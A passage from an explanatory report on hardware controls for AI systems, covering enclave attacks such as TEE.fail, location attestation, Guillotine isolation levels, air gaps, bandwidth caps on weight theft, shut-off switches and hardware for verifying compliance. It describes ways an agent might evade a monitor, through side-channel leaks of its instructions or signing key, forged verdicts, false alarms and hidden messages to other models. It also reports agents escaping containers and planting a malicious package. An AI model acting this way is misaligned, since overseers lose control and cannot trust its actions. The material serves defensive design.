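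In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that broke the main server enclaves. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the first two worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, works on DDR5 machines and affects the latest versions of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

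The TEE.fail attack requires equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. The researchers extracted secret keys from protected virtual machines. They also obtained the keys that sign attestation reports, which let them run GPU workloads outside any enclave while making the workloads appear to have NVIDIA's protection.

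An attacker can get one of these signing keys by buying his own server and attacking it, without touching the company's. Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so it can't distinguish his server from the company's. If he can also direct the verifier's connection to his machine, the company may send him the monitor's secrets.

The manufacturers had already excluded such attacks from what they promise their products will resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Intel decided not to request an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws for the two earlier attacks. It recommended a memory-integrity feature on some newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but the TEE.fail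 attack also affects those processor generations.

The weakness is in how these processors encrypt memory, so Sakurai expects a full repair to require new hardware and considers it unrealistic to wait for one in 2026. An earlier version of SGX for consumer machines used stronger encryption that resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance.

Schneier rejects the manufacturers' exclusion, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader who commented on the post, replied that enclaves are mainly useful against malicious software on the same system, and that resisting physical attack requires the tamper protection found in HSMs. Intel had stated this limit in its documents in 2021, which supports Stubbs on what the company promised. But Schneier has a point about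 what customers expect, because SecurityWeek describes these technologies as protection even against malicious insiders, many of whom can open a server.

### When the machine's holder is the adversary

The attacks matter most when whoever holds the server has a reason to cheat. The holder could be a hosting company that wants to copy a customer's model, an administrator with a key to the server room, or a government whose compliance with a treaty other states want to verify. Such an adversary can work in private for as long as necessary, with equipment that costs no more than a laptop. Unless someone else guards the machine, an enclave's attestation report is weak evidence that the adversary hasn't compromised it.

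An AI agent in a guarded data centre may take over the host's operating system, but it can't open the case and install equipment without a person's help. Locked cabinets and a rule that staff enter in pairs make that help harder to get. An enclave can therefore remain a strong barrier between an agent and its monitor, even though it fails against a well-placed insider.

Some attacks, however, require no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, who claim that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by observing caches and timing. Intel says that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. An agent in control of the host might use such a leak to learn the monitor's instructions, which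 would help it avoid detection, or the signing key, which would let it forge verdicts. The company should therefore apply Intel's guidance first to the code that handles keys.

A remote attacker could also use an attestation key that someone else had extracted from a machine outside the company's data centre. Physical security at the data centre doesn't prevent this, so the verifier has to reject reports from any machine the company doesn't recognise.

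### Proving where a machine is kept

Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds a certificate check to ordinary attestation. Every processor that supports one of the main enclaves has a unique identification number. The organisation that guards the machines signs a certificate for the number of each processor in them. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the processor's number has a valid certificate.

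An attacker who extracts a key from his own server gains nothing from copying the organisation's certificates, because the manufacturer has tied that key to his processor's number, which isn't in any of the certificates. The organisation can also cancel a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

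The scheme assumes that attackers never gain physical access to the certified machines. If someone extracts a server's key before delivery and the company then certifies the server, that person's forged reports will pass. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the relevant secrets when they install a machine. As with the list of approved software, the dishonest administrator must not be able to issue certificates alone, or he could certify a server to which he has physical access.

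In *Proof of Cloud*, the enclave and a TPM that the cloud provider certifies both record how the same virtual machine started. The verifier compares the two records, so an attacker can't combine an enclave report from his own machine with TPM evidence from the provider's. When the customer rents a whole physical server, the method also checks the hypervisor, which TEE Anchor does not do.

The team built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record enough about software loaded after start-up for the method to work. The team assumes that the cloud provider won't attack its own machines, because the harm to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This assumption is reasonable for most commercial customers, but less so if a government can compel the provider to cooperate. If the link to the TPM fails, the customer still has the enclave's normal protection.

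Sakurai, who designed the competing system, objects that TPMs have had flaws of their own and are slow, citing about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical chip. The delay matters little if the company checks the monitor at start-up and occasionally afterwards, but it would matter if the company wanted a new location proof for every action.

Several other schemes also identify who is responsible for a machine.

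| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for machines it guards | Relies on that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only with Intel's enclaves |
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for registered cloud providers | Works only with SEV-SNP and mainly serves cloud providers |
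| Proof of Cloud | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Needs a TPM and detailed measurements from the enclave |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations with a shared register | Needs costly checks, such as witnesses on site, and a majority vote |

These schemes let the verifier learn who guards a machine, which helps only if the verifier has reason to trust the guard. None of them repairs the processors' memory encryption. The Alliance's register is the hardest to run, but it may suit parties who distrust one another, because no member can approve a machine alone.

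The company's best option is probably to run the monitor on a rented confidential virtual machine. The company's administrator would control the software around the monitor but couldn't enter the provider's building. The provider's staff could open the server but would have little reason to help sabotage one customer's releases. If the company runs the monitor in its own server room and the administrator has a key to the room, a location certificate won't protect the monitor from him.

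## Separate processors, restricted links and physical shut-off

An enclave runs on the same processor as the host it is meant to be protected from, so an intruder who controls the host may still learn something from shared caches and timing. The company could avoid this by giving the supervisor its own processor and memory. It could also restrict the links through which an AI system reaches the outside world, and install a switch that cuts those links.

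### A supervisor with its own cores

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes how to isolate a dangerous AI model from its hypervisor in hardware. A modern processor contains several cores, each of which can run a program independently. In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest and the hypervisor may take turns on the same core, and each leaves traces in the core's caches that the other might read. Guillotine permanently assigns some cores to the model and others to the hypervisor. The model's cores have separate memory and caches, and no wires connect them to the hypervisor's memory, so a mistake in a memory table can't expose that memory to the model.

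A hypervisor core has one-way control over a model core, through wires that the model can't use. It can pause the model core, inspect and change its contents, clear its caches or turn it off. It can also stop the model core from running newly written machine code, so that a model can't rewrite its own program while it runs. However, an interpreter that is already loaded can still run a new script, because the processor treats the script as data.

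The model can't operate a network card, a disk or even a GPU directly. It has to ask:

1. The model writes a request in a small region of memory that both sides share, and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core operates the device itself.
3. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared memory and signals the model.

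The hardware limits how often the model can send signals, so it can't overwhelm the supervisor with them. The hypervisor can log or alter everything that passes. But the model can put hostile data in the shared memory, and a flaw in the code that reads its requests could let the model take over the hypervisor. The hypervisor is therefore meant to be small and formally verified, like seL4.

*Guillotine* sets out six levels of isolation.

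| Level | What happens to the model | How staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses the devices and connections the hypervisor allows | Not applicable |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more | Change the settings |
| Severed | It loses all outside contact, but its cores stay on for examination | Restore its access |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
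| Decapitation | As for offline, but the switches also damage the cables | Replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines | Build a new installation |

Besides the administrators' votes, Guillotine has a safeguard for when communication fails. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' control console exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. This deals with an agent that freezes its host, because the missing heartbeats trigger the shutdown without the monitor having to raise an alarm.

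The paper doesn't specify how often to send heartbeats or how many can go missing. If one goes out every second and the link loses 0.1% of them at random, a rule that reacts to a single loss would shut the system down about 86 times a day. Requiring three losses in a row would reduce false shutdowns to about one in 32 years, but the model could run unsupervised for about three seconds. Real faults often lose many heartbeats at once, so false shutdowns would be more frequent than this. A heartbeat also shows only that the supervisor is running, and a supervisor that an agent has deceived will keep sending them.

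### What the design assumes

Mickens and his colleagues report no prototype and no measurements. The overhead could be considerable, because every command to a GPU has to pass through the hypervisor, and the tests on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs showed that a delay of microseconds on each command can slow a model noticeably. Parts of the idea may be possible on existing chips. Cliche, Brock and colleagues describe linking security domains on a commercial AMD chip by tying programs to particular cores and using programmable circuits on the same chip to transfer data.

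*Guillotine* makes a larger assumption, which is that its detector can recognise when a model is misbehaving. It treats this detector as a black box inside the trusted computing base. The hardware would protect the detector from tampering and give it excellent evidence, including the model's internal calculations. But if the detector fails to recognise sabotage, the model stays at the standard level.

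The design also protects the machine that runs the model, but the agent may cause damage elsewhere. The software company's agents use a model on the provider's servers and run their commands in the company's virtual machines. Only the provider could install Guillotine, and Guillotine's hypervisor would have access to the text of each command but not to its effects at the company. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the containers and servers that handled their commands, and a perfectly isolated model could have sent the same commands through an approved connection.

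Guillotine machines identify themselves to other computers and refuse to connect to one another, to prevent dangerous models from working together to improve themselves. Connections to ordinary machines need limits too, because models could still leave messages on a third machine that they can all reach, as OpenAI's agents did on the package server.

### An isolated network with an inner zone

An air gap means that a system has no connection to outside networks. The most detailed plan for using one in AI development is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. SL5, or Security Level 5, comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. A system at this level must withstand an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*,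 current best practice at leading AI companies does not meet this level.

The draft describes two nested zones. A laboratory would develop, train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. That network could cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it.

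This network contains smaller zones for the machines that handle model weights. The draft calls them "Weight Enclaves", but they are unrelated to processor enclaves. Each weight zone stays within a single building or site and runs only software that the laboratory has tested and signed. Nobody can write and run code interactively there. Experiments designed by a model run in a confined environment outside the weight zone, where the rules are looser.

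Thiergart and colleagues also set requirements for the AI chips in these zones. Each chip would control which parts of its memory the server could read, and the server couldn't override this even with full administrator rights. The chip would run only signed code, encrypt its traffic with other chips and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet this standard because their isolation depends on an enclave in the server's processor. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the processor from the trusted computing base, which suggests that the requirement is feasible.

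An air gap doesn't stop every attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks and signals leaking from equipment among the possible routes of attack. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached machines without an internet connection at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from the protected rooms and requires shielding against radio signals, but staff still have to bring in software and training data.

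Incoming data would wait in a separate staging area until automated tools had checked it, and a person would review at least some of what the tools flagged. But nobody has a reliable detector for text or code designed to mislead an AI model. The paper itself describes the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. If a poisoned document gets through, the air gap makes it harder for the affected model to send secrets out, but the model can still sabotage work inside.

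The draft counts misaligned models as insider threats, although version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for them. According to the draft, the defences against states should also address much of this threat. That seems right for theft, but less so for sabotage, since the laboratory authorises its models to do the research they might sabotage.

### Links that carry data one way

Many systems need a connection that carries data in only one direction. A data diode enforces this physically. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so an intruder who takes over the software at either end still can't send anything backwards.

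The company could use a data diode to send its agents' records to the log server. An agent that found a flaw in the log server might still send it a malicious record, but would receive no reply, which would make an attack much harder to develop and control. The log server also couldn't acknowledge records or request missing ones. The sender therefore usually has to send extra copies of its messages and number them so that the receiver can at least detect a gap.

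OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* explains that a diode doesn't inspect what crosses it, so a malicious file passes as easily as a legitimate one. OPSWAT is a security vendor, but the point follows from how the device works. Systems that move data between networks of different sensitivity therefore usually combine several parts. *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* describes a control on which machines may connect, a content inspector that applies the approved policy, and a diode that allows data to flow in only one direction.

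A one-way link suits recording much better than authorising, because a log server only has to receive data, whereas a monitor that approves actions also has to return its verdicts. An intruder may be able to hide information in that return path, for example in the timing of the replies. The company can limit how much can be hidden by allowing only a fixed-length message with the verdict and its signature, sent at regular intervals.

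### Capping the outbound link

A link can also protect large files by being slow. Suppose a model's weights occupy one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits:

at 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

at 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

Over the slower link, a theft that would have taken 13 minutes takes three months. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever method he used. This guarantee holds even if every monitor fails, provided that the limit covers every way out and the intruder can't change it. The SL5 draft therefore calls for hardware to enforce the limit on each weight zone.

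Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reported in May 2025 that the company already limited outbound traffic. At that stage the limits worked together with detection, since the security systems could block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become strict enough over time to make it very difficult for an attacker to take the model weights unnoticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn where its data was going.

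The 93 days may be too optimistic, because a thief can compress the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100, since a thief doesn't need a copy that works immediately. They model the chance of escaping detection as:

P(success) = (1 − p)ᵀ

where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. Applied to the one-terabyte example, this gives:

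| Compression | Time at 1 megabit a second | Thief succeeds if p = 1% | Thief succeeds if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 39% | 0.9% |
| 16 times | 5.8 days | 94% | 74% |
| 100 times | 22 hours | 99% | 95% |

The cap mainly delays theft, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices. OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks to contain its agents after they first reached the internet. A response that took as long would be fast enough to stop the uncompressed theft but not the others.

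The evidence for the higher compression figures is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold, and its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they based this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and did not test what the restored model could do. A defender should probably plan for at least 16-fold compression, which in the example would mean lowering the cap to 62.5 kilobits a second to restore the 93 days.

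Such a low cap also restricts legitimate use. Rinberg and colleagues measure about 17 bits per token, so a link at that speed carries about five 700-token answers per second. Asking the model to shorten its answers and then compressing them reduces them to about 3% of their original size, so the link could carry roughly 175 per second. This might be enough for a laboratory's own researchers, but not for a popular public service.

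The same team tested a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and receives ten bits in reply. On the easier tests, the small model solved between 23% and 72% of the problems that it had previously failed and a stronger model had solved. However, the 72% comes from only 12 problems, and the small model reached 67% on them by answering its own questions. On a much harder exam, it solved 7.9% with the stronger model's answers and 6.5% with its own. The stronger model was also given the correct solutions. Ten bits can therefore carry some useful help, but most of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work.

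A low bandwidth cap can also hinder oversight. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the weight zone. But OpenAI's monitors read this reasoning to detect misbehaviour. A laboratory that followed the suggestion would have to run its monitor inside the weight zone or reserve part of the link for it. The draft does not specify the exact speed. It also prohibits network links between weight zones, so larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

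Limiting a link's speed protects small secrets much less than it protects model weights. Even at 1 megabit a second, a link carries about 10.8 gigabytes a day. At that speed, a 100-megabyte collection of source code takes 800 seconds to send, as long as the weights took on the fast link, and a 256-bit signing key takes about a quarter of a millisecond. Passwords, instructions to another agent and a summary of a research discovery are equally hard to stop with a speed limit.

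The software company would gain little from a bandwidth cap because it doesn't hold its model's weights, and the secrets it most needs to protect are small enough to pass through a capped link. It would gain more from keeping its signing key in an HSM and allowing its agents to contact only a short list of approved destinations.

### When to pull the plug

The company's network cut-off deals with an attack already under way. It is independent of the agents only if they can't reach its controls. If an intruder controls the ordinary network, an administrator's command sent over it may fail, but a separately wired switch on the cable or power supply will still work. This kind of switch belongs to the operator, unlike the shut-off mechanisms that some people have proposed building into chips for governments to use.

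The hard part of using a simple shut-off switch is deciding when to trigger it. OpenAI's internal monitor averaged roughly seven moderate-severity alerts a day. If each had cut the network, staff would soon have disabled the mechanism. A cut-off triggered only by alerts of the highest severity would have caused no false shutdowns, but it would not have responded to a real attack that the monitor rated as moderate.

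As a rough rule, a shutdown that costs C and would prevent harm H is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds C ÷ H. If stopping the coding agents for a day costs the company $200,000 and a sabotaged release would cost $20 million, the company should stop them when that probability is above 1%. Burning down a data centre worth billions of dollars makes sense only if the harm would be catastrophic and nothing milder would work.

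Steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed are therefore more useful than drastic ones, because staff can take them on weaker evidence. Guillotine's severed level also leaves the machines on, so investigators can examine what is in memory, most of which disappears when the power goes off. Destroying the installation would destroy most of the evidence about what the model had done.

Disconnecting the company's machines stops its own agents from acting there, but it doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. The provider's model continues to serve other customers, and programs an agent has already installed on outside machines keep running. Disconnecting Anthropic's test machine, for example, wouldn't have removed Claude's malicious package from the outside systems that ran it. The company also has to cancel the agents' passwords and keys, since someone could use stolen ones from another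 network.

This makes early action important, and a bandwidth cap can help. If the cap is 1 megabit a second and the company that holds the weights discovers an intrusion within a day, at most about 1% of a one-terabyte file can have left. Heavy compression could let an intruder take a larger share of the weights in that time, but without a cap the whole file could leave in minutes.

The decision to shut down a system is harder when people depend on it. A company can usually manage without coding agents for a day. If a hospital uses an AI system to assign beds and schedule staff, an abrupt shutdown could harm patients. Before an emergency, the hospital needs a substitute, such as an older program or a paper procedure that staff practise regularly. Otherwise, whoever controls the switch may hesitate too long. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert even though no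 customers relied on it.

An attacker may also want to cause a shutdown. He could block Guillotine's heartbeats to take a competitor's service offline, or persuade a few administrators to vote for tighter isolation. Thiergart and colleagues list keeping systems available among their security objectives, and a switch that is easy to trigger makes this harder. An agent could also provoke repeated false alarms until staff made the trigger less sensitive. The monitor and log should have separate power and network connections from the agents, because otherwise an attacker could use the switch to hide his activity from investigators.

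### Failing closed and failing open

The company also has to decide what happens when the safeguard itself breaks. A control can fail closed, blocking everything until someone repairs it, or fail open, letting everything through. Security engineers usually prefer controls at a network's edge to fail closed. Myctrl.tools lists "Fail secure" among the controls in the US government's baseline for its most sensitive systems. Failing closed interrupts service, however, and the SL5 draft does not settle how to provide backups for encryption devices that fail this way.

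Industrial engineers first decide which state is safe. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the reaction. A fuel valve on a furnace typically has a spring that closes it when the power or air supply fails. In the same plant, a valve that supplies cooling water may need to open when that happens, and the electric lock on a fire exit should release so that people can get out.

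Plants also use several sensors to avoid relying on one. Suppose that in a given period each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and, if there is real danger, a 1% chance of missing it. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

| Rule for shutting down | False shutdown | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
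| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last rule is popular because it reduces both kinds of error. The company could use it for its monitors, but three copies of one language model would probably make the same mistakes. Safety engineers face a similar problem and may combine sensors that measure different things, such as pressure and temperature. The company might similarly combine the monitor's verdict with unexpected network traffic recorded at the gateway and a mismatch between the HSM's signature count and the release log.

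Intruders can also target the shutdown system itself. In 2017, attackers gained access to the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and altered the Triconex controllers that were supposed to stop the plant in dangerous conditions. Each controller had a physical key switch that could have blocked changes to its program, but staff had left the switch in the position that allowed them. Some controllers then detected a fault and shut the plant down, which limited the damage and led the owner to investigate and discover the attack.

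For the software company, releases and changes to customer data should fail closed, because a delay usually does much less harm than a sabotaged release. Agents that only read code or draft documents could continue briefly without the monitor, as long as their network restrictions still work. Machines should keep sending records after they are isolated. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, which discusses British and American advice on connecting industrial systems, recommends one-way gateways for this purpose, because they can carry essential data out of a plant during an emergency in which ordinary firewalls may not connect it to other networks. Waterfall sells these gateways, but the approach suits the software company's log well. Investigators could keep receiving records from the isolated machines, and nobody outside could use that link to send the agents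 new instructions.

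## Hardware that proves compliance to outsiders

The software company uses its safeguards to protect itself, so the company as a whole has no reason to falsify its own attestation reports. A regulator or a rival state can't assume this about the owner of the machines it wants to check. If two countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size, each needs to know what the other's data centres are doing. But each country can open its own machines in private, and could use the physical attacks that broke the main processor enclaves in 2025 to sign false reports with genuine keys.

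The inspecting side may be dishonest too. Cankaya calls the inspected side the prover and the inspecting side the verifier in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The prover may want to break the agreement secretly, and the verifier may want to use inspections to steal models, code and customers' data. A neutral inspector could solve both problems, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would trust (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

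Existing rules rely on what developers report. For example, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of AI training. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

The verifier does have one advantage, which is that a country that wants to stay in the agreement has to hide its cheating. Cankaya uses a standard result from cryptography, that cheating doesn't pay when:

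chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a country would gain 10 units from a secret training run and lose 100 if exposed, a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. Verification can therefore work without preventing every violation. It won't deter a country willing to break the agreement openly, and stopping that country would require hardware that enforces the rules.

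### A rule-checker sealed in with the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which could verify and enforce compliance. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which observes the chip's work, checks it against a set of rules and signs a statement of the result. It could certify, for instance, that a model took less than the agreed number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If the parties choose, it could also block work that breaks the rules.

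*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends an interlock, which places the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip. Because all work has to pass through it, the guarantee processor doesn't need to rely on the chip's reports of its own activity. An interlock also helps with overseeing large training runs, which use thousands of chips. Each chip on its own seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, but an interlock can record which chips exchange data. It can also encrypt the data so that only approved chips can read it, which limits how many can work together.

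Encryption at this speed takes considerable computing power. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte. An NVIDIA H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting all of that traffic would take:

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4% of the chip's capacity

The figure would be about 11% for an interlock between the chip and its main memory, but only 0.5% for one on the slower link to the wider network. The network card is therefore a promising place for the interlock. Many network cards already contain processors and encryption circuits, and another manufacturer can supply a replacement card without redesigning the AI chip. But the card handles only traffic between servers, so it would need direct access to the chips' memory to monitor activity inside a server.

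The enclosure has to prevent the owner from bypassing all this. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which may be enough to deter a country that wants to cheat secretly. A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a fine conducting mesh in its walls and sensors that detect a break. If they did, it would immediately erase the secret keys and could destroy the chip with a voltage surge.

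AI chips make such an enclosure hard to build. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls have to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but chips sometimes fail. If a rack holds 72 chips and each has a 3% chance of failing within a year (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97⁷², or about 89%. Designers would have to include spare chips or let someone open the enclosure for repairs.

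A rival state also needs a reason to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and scanning randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the result that at least two of them give. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone else would have the power to approve changes to the rules. The processor could block the chip if the owner failed to install an approved update every three months, for example.

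Most of the system was still a proposal when the two reports appeared in April 2025.

| Part | What existed | What was only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures a chip's power use, and open designs for security processors | A processor that checks detailed rules about AI training |
| Interlock | Network cards with their own processors and encryption | A card that checks or enforces rules agreed between states |
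| Enclosure | Four cryptographic devices certified at Level 4 of the FIPS 140 standard | An enclosure that can cool an AI chip and resist a state's attack |

The enclosure is the weakest part. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best available enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because if opening one enclosure undetected cost $100,000, a country would have to spend $1 billion to do this for 10,000 chips.

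Deployment could also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading chip designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, but they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they give much of their attention to parts that can be added to existing machines. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early ones may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

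### Checking without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya doubts that two rival states can agree to trust any complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a flaw in a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon without changing the visible layout. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

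In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers, and the system compares their results. The parts that both sides must trust contain no digital logic. One example is a fibre splitter, made of glass strands fused together so that light from one cable enters two. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

Suppose a customer asks an AI model in the prover's data centre to summarise a contract, and the agreement allows only approved models. The check would work as follows:

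1. The request enters a group of servers over a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable copies all the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches. It has fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram, and it doesn't know where the customer's request begins or ends.
3. The hashes leave through equipment that belongs to the prover, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes any information hidden in the light or its timing. Splitters let both sides confirm that they have the same hashes.
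4. The prover computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the verifier happens to choose this job for a random check. It sends its demand over a one-way link.
6. The prover supplies the original traffic to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. The prover, the verifier and a third party have each provided some of them.
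7. Each party's computers check the hashes, reconstruct the request and run the declared model again to see if it gives the same answer. They also check that the model is on the approved list.
8. If all the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. The contract and the model never leave the data centre.

The prover fails outright if it can't produce traffic that matches the hashes. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the computers disagree with one another, the two sides investigate. The verifier's computer could leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the parties would also have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

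Running the model again and getting exactly the same result is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1. For an AI model, the order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the chips divide the work and how many requests they process together. The prover would have to record all of these, although only the last normally changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay with a small model, Qwen3 4B, but the software still needs to become much faster.

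The verifier may also need a fast AI chip that it doesn't fully trust. A small, trusted computer can give that chip the customer's request but withhold the recorded answer. A compromised chip then can't copy the answer and has to do the computation to match it.

### How many jobs to check

The verifier doesn't need to check everything. If a fraction p of the jobs break the rules and it checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

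P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of jobs that break the rules | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 3% |

The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so a few thousand checks can cover a very large data centre. Sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating but poor at finding rare misuse, such as a single request for help with a weapon among 100,000 requests.

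The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation when it examines one. This is reasonable when checking which model ran, but an AI inspector may have to judge what a job was for. If it recognises only half the violations it examines, 300 checks detect a 1% violation rate 78% of the time instead of 95%. Cankaya also warns that the material under inspection could contain hidden instructions to the inspector.

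Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers. Such a proof lets a party show that it did a calculation correctly without disclosing the data. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take the GPU 28 days, which a state could easily afford. But no one has yet worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

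### What the guards have to do

The taps are useless if the prover can send data by another route. Cameras or guards therefore have to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, and inspectors have to examine samples of the equipment. Sensors would monitor the servers for radio and sound signals. Cankaya aims to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, too slow for most large-scale AI work, rather than eliminate them all. The verifier could also fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for parts of it back within a tight deadline, which would expose a machine that had kept space for a hidden model.

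None of this would reveal a data centre that the prover never declared. Ansari suggests finding such sites through their electricity use and through infrared images, which can show the heat of a large site.

No one has built the complete system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to attract corrections. The draft leaves open what should happen after a mismatch, which might come from cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The parties can't treat every fault as a violation without soon destroying the agreement, but accepting every excuse would remove the deterrent.

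For two rival states, Cankaya's approach still looks more practical than flexHEGs. It could use existing components, and Cankaya aims for deployment within months at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. It also doesn't depend on an enclosure that states can probably open. Its main disadvantages are that it needs permanent physical monitoring at every site and can only report a violation, whereas a flexHEG could block one.

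### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari's April 2026 review includes these designs among 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. It rates them on a four-point scale, and some appear more than once because one version is closer to use than another.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training from usage data; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licences based on developers' reports |
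| Near-term | Recognising disguised training; customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries | Attestation with existing commercial enclaves | External limits on cluster networks; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
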